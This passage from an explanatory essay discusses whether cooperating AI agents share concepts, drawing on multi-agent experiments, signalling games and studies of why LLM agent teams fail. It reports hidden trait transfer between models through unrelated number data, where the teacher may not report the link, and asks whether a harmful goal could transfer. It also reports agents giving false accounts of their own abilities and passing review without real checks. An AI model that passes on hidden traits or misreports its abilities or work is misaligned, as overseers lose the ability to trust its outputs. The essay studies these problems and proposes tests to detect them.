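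In these language-model experiments, the students already had the concepts. Tang and colleagues chose animals that their models were already fairly likely to name, and fine-tuning made the models more likely to name one of them. The digit student, by contrast, acquired categories it had lacked and applied them to new images, but only when it and its teacher began as copies of the same network. So far, quite different models have passed on a preference but not a new set of categories.

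Tang and colleagues ran their detailed experiments on models far smaller than those most people use, and they tested only animals, trees and colours. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general ability. The results show that transfer does not require a shared starting point, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be in a commercial model, or whether a complex skill or a harmful goal would transfer in the same way.

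Even so, the models in these experiments overlap in a way that an agreed vocabulary does not capture. A formal ontology for the number lists would need only "number" and "separator", and both models could follow it perfectly while the preference passed between them. The transfer depends on how each model's weights happen to connect numbers with animals. Neither model states this connection, and the teacher may be unable to report it. Removing every mention of the animal from the text doesn't remove the connection. Engineers can look for such transfer as Tang and colleagues did, by training a second student on data from a teacher without the trait and comparing the two students on questions unrelated to the lesson.

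## Whether successful cooperation shows shared concepts

When two agents complete a task together, observers usually conclude that the agents understood each other. Often they have little else to go on, because they can't inspect the agents or compare their categories directly. This conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The agents really completed the task.
- They needed each other's messages to do it.
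- The messages could help only if both agents interpreted them in the same way.
- Agents that interpret a message alike during the task would also do so in other cases.

Scores don't always show correctly whether a team completed its task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a chess program, written by a team of agents, that compiled and passed review but was unusable because nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. The tests with swapped messages showed that a team can also succeed when the content of its messages makes no difference. The two assumptions about interpretation are harder to check.

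### Reaching a goal without a common language

Messages can help even when two parties start with no common language. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2009) considers a user that needs a server's help to achieve something in the world. In one example, a computer has to print an image but doesn't know which format the printer expects. It can try one format after another and look at what comes out.

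The user needs a yes-or-no check, called sensing, on whether it is making progress. The check must be safe, meaning that it eventually reports failure if the user is making no progress. It must also be viable, meaning that it keeps reporting success when the user follows a strategy that suits the server. The user then goes through a list of all possible strategies, moving to the next whenever the check reports failure. Once it reaches a strategy that suits the server, the check keeps reporting success and the user stays with it. So if the server can help at least one user whose progress can be checked in this way, it can help this one too.

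Juba and Sudan had proved a narrower result in 2008, about a weak computer that tries to get a powerful one to solve problems for it. The weak computer checks its progress by questioning the powerful one until it has good evidence that the answer is right.

The cost of this method grows with the position of the right strategy in the list. Goldreich and colleagues show that no general method can avoid a cost of this kind. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret string of ℓ bits. After m messages, the user has tried at most m of the 2^ℓ possible strings, so its chance of having found a randomly chosen one is at most m/2^ℓ. If m is half of 2^ℓ, there is at least an even chance that all m attempts have failed. The expected number of errors is therefore at least

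½ · 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^(ℓ−2),

which is more than 260,000 for a string of only 20 bits. Two systems that already share some vocabulary save most of this search, because they can begin with strategies that are likely to work.

A printer can print an invoice without any concept of an invoice. Goldreich and colleagues would not count this as a gap in understanding, since they identify the meaning of communication with the goal it achieves. They refer to Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. Their view is a reasonable account of what a message is for, but it ties understanding to one goal at a time. Their theorem also allows the user any finite number of errors, and guarantees only that the user recovers from misunderstandings it can sense. A user that misjudges a new kind of case can still count as successful if it notices the failure and changes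 its strategy.

### Two agents that use words in opposite ways

Some researchers distinguish being able to do a task together from sharing concepts. In *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems*, Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije (2025) say that agents have a task-oriented understanding when they interpret the necessary concepts similarly enough for the task. The framework is meant for groups that include people, whose interpretations nobody can observe directly, and it treats task success as indirect evidence of understanding.

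Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, tested that assumption with simulated agents. In each round, the sender sees a lamp that is red or green and sends a word. The receiver, in another room, hears the word and opens or closes a switch. Both get the same reward, but the sender never sees what the receiver did, and neither knows which action each colour requires. The agents take turns in the two roles and keep using whatever has brought rewards. Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Two agents can then settle on the following habits.

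| Sender | Lamp | Word | Receiver's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | "ba" | B opens the switch | Yes |
| A | Green | "du" | B closes the switch | Yes |
| B | Red | "du" | A opens the switch | Yes |
| B | Green | "ba" | A closes the switch | Yes |

A and B succeed every time, although "ba" means red when A says it and green when B does. If A assumed that B used the words the same way, it would conclude that a red lamp requires closing the switch, which is the opposite of the truth.

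Kondylidis and colleagues ran the two-agent game 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds each. By the end, the agents earned the full reward, but in only 49% of rounds the receiver responded to the word as the sender would have. Their responses always matched in about 40% of the runs and never matched in another 40%. When a third agent joined, the average reward was still only 80% of the maximum after another 10,000 rounds. The groups that failed to recover were those whose first two members had used the words in opposite ways.

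The misunderstanding almost disappeared when there were three agents from the start. If A's words work for both B and C, then B and C must react to them in the same way. If B's words work for both A and C, then A and C must react alike. All three therefore react alike, and they must also choose the same words for the same lamp. This argument holds only if every pair interacts. When two of the three agents never met during training, opposite uses were as common as in the two-agent game.

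This is an extreme case, because the agents share nothing except the word and the reward. If A knew that red requires opening the switch, it could notice that its two uses of "ba" conflict. Agents built on language models usually know much more about their common task, so a complete reversal is less likely. The experiment still shows that messages can help even when the agents interpret them differently. A third agent is an easy safeguard to add, but it covers only the situations that the agents have met.

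### Signals for photographs and for noise

Agents can also agree on something other than the concept an observer would attribute to them. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated two games devised by Lazaridou and colleagues. In the easier game, the sender and receiver see the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. Only the sender knows which photograph is the target, and it sends one of 100 symbols to help the receiver pick it. In the harder game, the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should push the agents towards using symbols for kinds of thing.

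Both agents received the photographs as activations from a network trained to classify images. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the agents' representations much as Laakso and Cottrell had compared networks, but used similarities instead of distances.

| | Same photographs | Different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that succeeded | 96 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
| Correlation between sender and receiver | 0.98 | 0.90 |
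| Correlation of sender and receiver with the input | 0.33 for both | 0.40 and 0.37 |
| Best run's score on photographs, where chance is 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Best run's score on random noise | 95% | 87% |

The agents' representations had become almost the same as each other's but less similar to the input. The sender in the easier game treated two similar photographs of avocados as very different (similarity −0.27) and a cabin and a telephone as nearly identical (0.94). The agents could also tell each other which of two patterns of random noise was the target, even though noise depicts no objects.

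Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents compare low-level properties of the two images and have learned no concepts of the things shown. This seems right for the easier game but may go too far for the harder one, because agents that see different photographs can reach 83% only by using something that pictures of the same kind have in common. Their success on noise shows that they can succeed without concepts, but they may still use concepts when they look at photographs.

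They also found that the sender changed its symbol for more than 99% of noise pairs when the other pattern became the target. They take this as a sign that the symbols express comparisons, such as "the brighter one", which would fit a beaver in one pair and not in the next. But a sender with a separate name for each pattern would also change its symbol, so this test alone is weak evidence that the symbols express comparisons.

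*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) likens such signals to hashes, short codes that identify an image without describing it. In that study, the receiver had to pick the target out of 128 images. The study varied the network that processes the images to find what encourages more meaningful signals. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that when agents rely on a fixed, pre-trained vision network, their signals can be related to the input but reveal little about how the agents perceive it.

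Success was a fairly good sign here that the agents shared something, since pairs that failed the easier game had a correlation of only 0.39. But it did not show what they shared, and the researchers learned more about that by changing the input.

### Why teams of language models fail

Agents built on language models share a language from the start, so their failures might show how often differing concepts hinder cooperation. Cemri and colleagues studied 1,642 records from seven systems in which teams of such agents worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Experts read about 150 records and identified 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then checked the whole collection for them. None of the 14 is a difference in concepts. The table regroups the failures by possible cause. The percentages add up to about 100, so they are best read as shares of all the failures found.

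| Possible problem | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) or the agent's role (1.5%) | 13.3% |
| Missing information | Losing the conversation's history (2.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), withholding information (0.85%) | 5.9% |
| Misunderstanding, possibly of a concept | Not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) | 8.7% |
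| Managing the work | Repeating steps (15.7%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), drifting off the task (7.4%) | 48.7% |
| Checking the result | Checking wrongly (9.1%) or too little (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

The categories describe what went wrong in the conversation, and Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can have different causes, so the 8.7% figure can't be used to estimate how many failures come from differing concepts. Most agents that fail to ask for clarification probably just guess, while two agents that mean different things by "finished" might be counted as not recognising when to stop. In one clear case of missing information, a supervisor agent kept failing to log in because the agent responsible for a phone service hadn't told it what form the username had to take, and nothing suggests that the two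 had different concepts of a username.

The instructions contributed to the failures, though the data doesn't show how much. With the same model and user request, clearer roles raised one system's success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check against the task's overall aim raised it by 15.6%.

The study was very unlikely to find differences that arise from separate training, because each set of records lists only one language model. The agents in a team had different instructions but the same weights. A low rate of conceptual mismatch among them would be weak evidence of a low rate in teams that mix models from different developers.

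The failure counts need careful interpretation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 categories to newer models and found that some failures are almost as common when agents succeed. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, but they checked results wrongly in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models used as judges can give different reasons for the same failure.

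Later studies mostly link failures to how agents handle each other's claims. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions and found that many errors began only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Agents sometimes agreed too early or dropped a correct minority answer, so agreement within a team is weak evidence that its members understand the question in the same way.

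*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private documents. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Whether they contacted one another depended mainly on the task's wording, and no agent checked another's factual claim against a source. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The overall score credited completed tasks and did not show such problems.

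The main findings of Shekkizhar and colleagues held for every model they tested, so differences between the models' concepts are not needed to explain them. But agents that never check each other's claims would be slow to discover a difference in concepts. A direct test would give the same tasks to teams that use a single model and to mixed teams of similar ability. Whenever a team failed, the researchers would supply the missing information or clearer instructions and let it try again. The failures that remained and were more common in mixed teams would be the most likely to come from a difference in concepts.

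### Tests that go beyond task success

Suppose agent A manages a food warehouse and tells agent B to put the perishable goods from each delivery in the cold room. A counts goods as perishable if they would spoil within a week unless kept cold. B has learned to treat goods as perishable if they come in the refrigerated lorry.

| Delivery | By A's rule | By B's rule | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
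| Milk and fish, in the refrigerated lorry | Perishable | Perishable | Puts them in the cold room |
| Rice and tinned soup, in the ordinary lorry | Not perishable | Not perishable | Puts them on the shelf |
| Milk, in the ordinary lorry because the other has broken down | Perishable | Not perishable | Leaves the milk on the shelf to spoil |

The agents might cooperate perfectly for years before the lorry breaks down. Testing B on new goods would not necessarily reveal the problem sooner, because B will store a new product such as yoghurt correctly if it comes in the refrigerated lorry. As with the colour networks, the test has to separate two features that have always occurred together.

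To test combination, A could ask whether milk or fish is more perishable. Both came in the same lorry, so B has nothing to rank them by. Changing the goal can also remove the cue that B relies on. If A asks B to plan next month's order so that few perishable goods are left over, B has to judge goods that no lorry has delivered yet.

A could also ask B to explain what "perishable" means. If B answers "whatever comes in the refrigerated lorry", A has found the problem without losing any milk. But an agent built on a language model may give the dictionary definition and still sort by lorry. To catch this, a third agent could sort some deliveries using only B's explanation, and A could compare the results with B's sorting. The deliveries would again have to include a case like the milk in the ordinary lorry.

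The tests differ in what they detect, as a comparison with the lamp game shows.

| Test | The lamp game | The warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| More of the usual cases | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| A responds to its own message | Finds the problem, because A closes the switch when it hears its own word for red | Finds nothing in the usual deliveries |
| A new partner | Finds the problem, because no choice of "ba" or "du" works with both A and B | Finds it only if the partner's deliveries differ |
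| A new case | Finds nothing, because a third colour has no word yet | Finds the problem if the lorry and the goods don't match |
| A combination | Does not apply, because the agents never combine words | Finds the problem |
| A changed goal | Finds the problem if the receiver must name the lamp's colour | Finds the problem if no lorry is involved |
| An explanation | Finds the problem, because A and B give different colours for "ba" | Finds the problem if B reports the rule it uses |

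B can also fail a test because it lacks information. If B leaves the milk on the shelf because nobody told it that milk spoils, one sentence will fix the mistake. If B knows that milk spoils within days and still leaves it there, missing information is no longer a good explanation.

Choosing the cases is difficult because A doesn't know B's rule. A can look for features that past deliveries of perishable goods shared, such as the lorry, the supplier or the packaging, and arrange deliveries that each break one of these patterns. This would expose B's reliance on the lorry, but not a rule based on a feature that A doesn't record or has no concept of.
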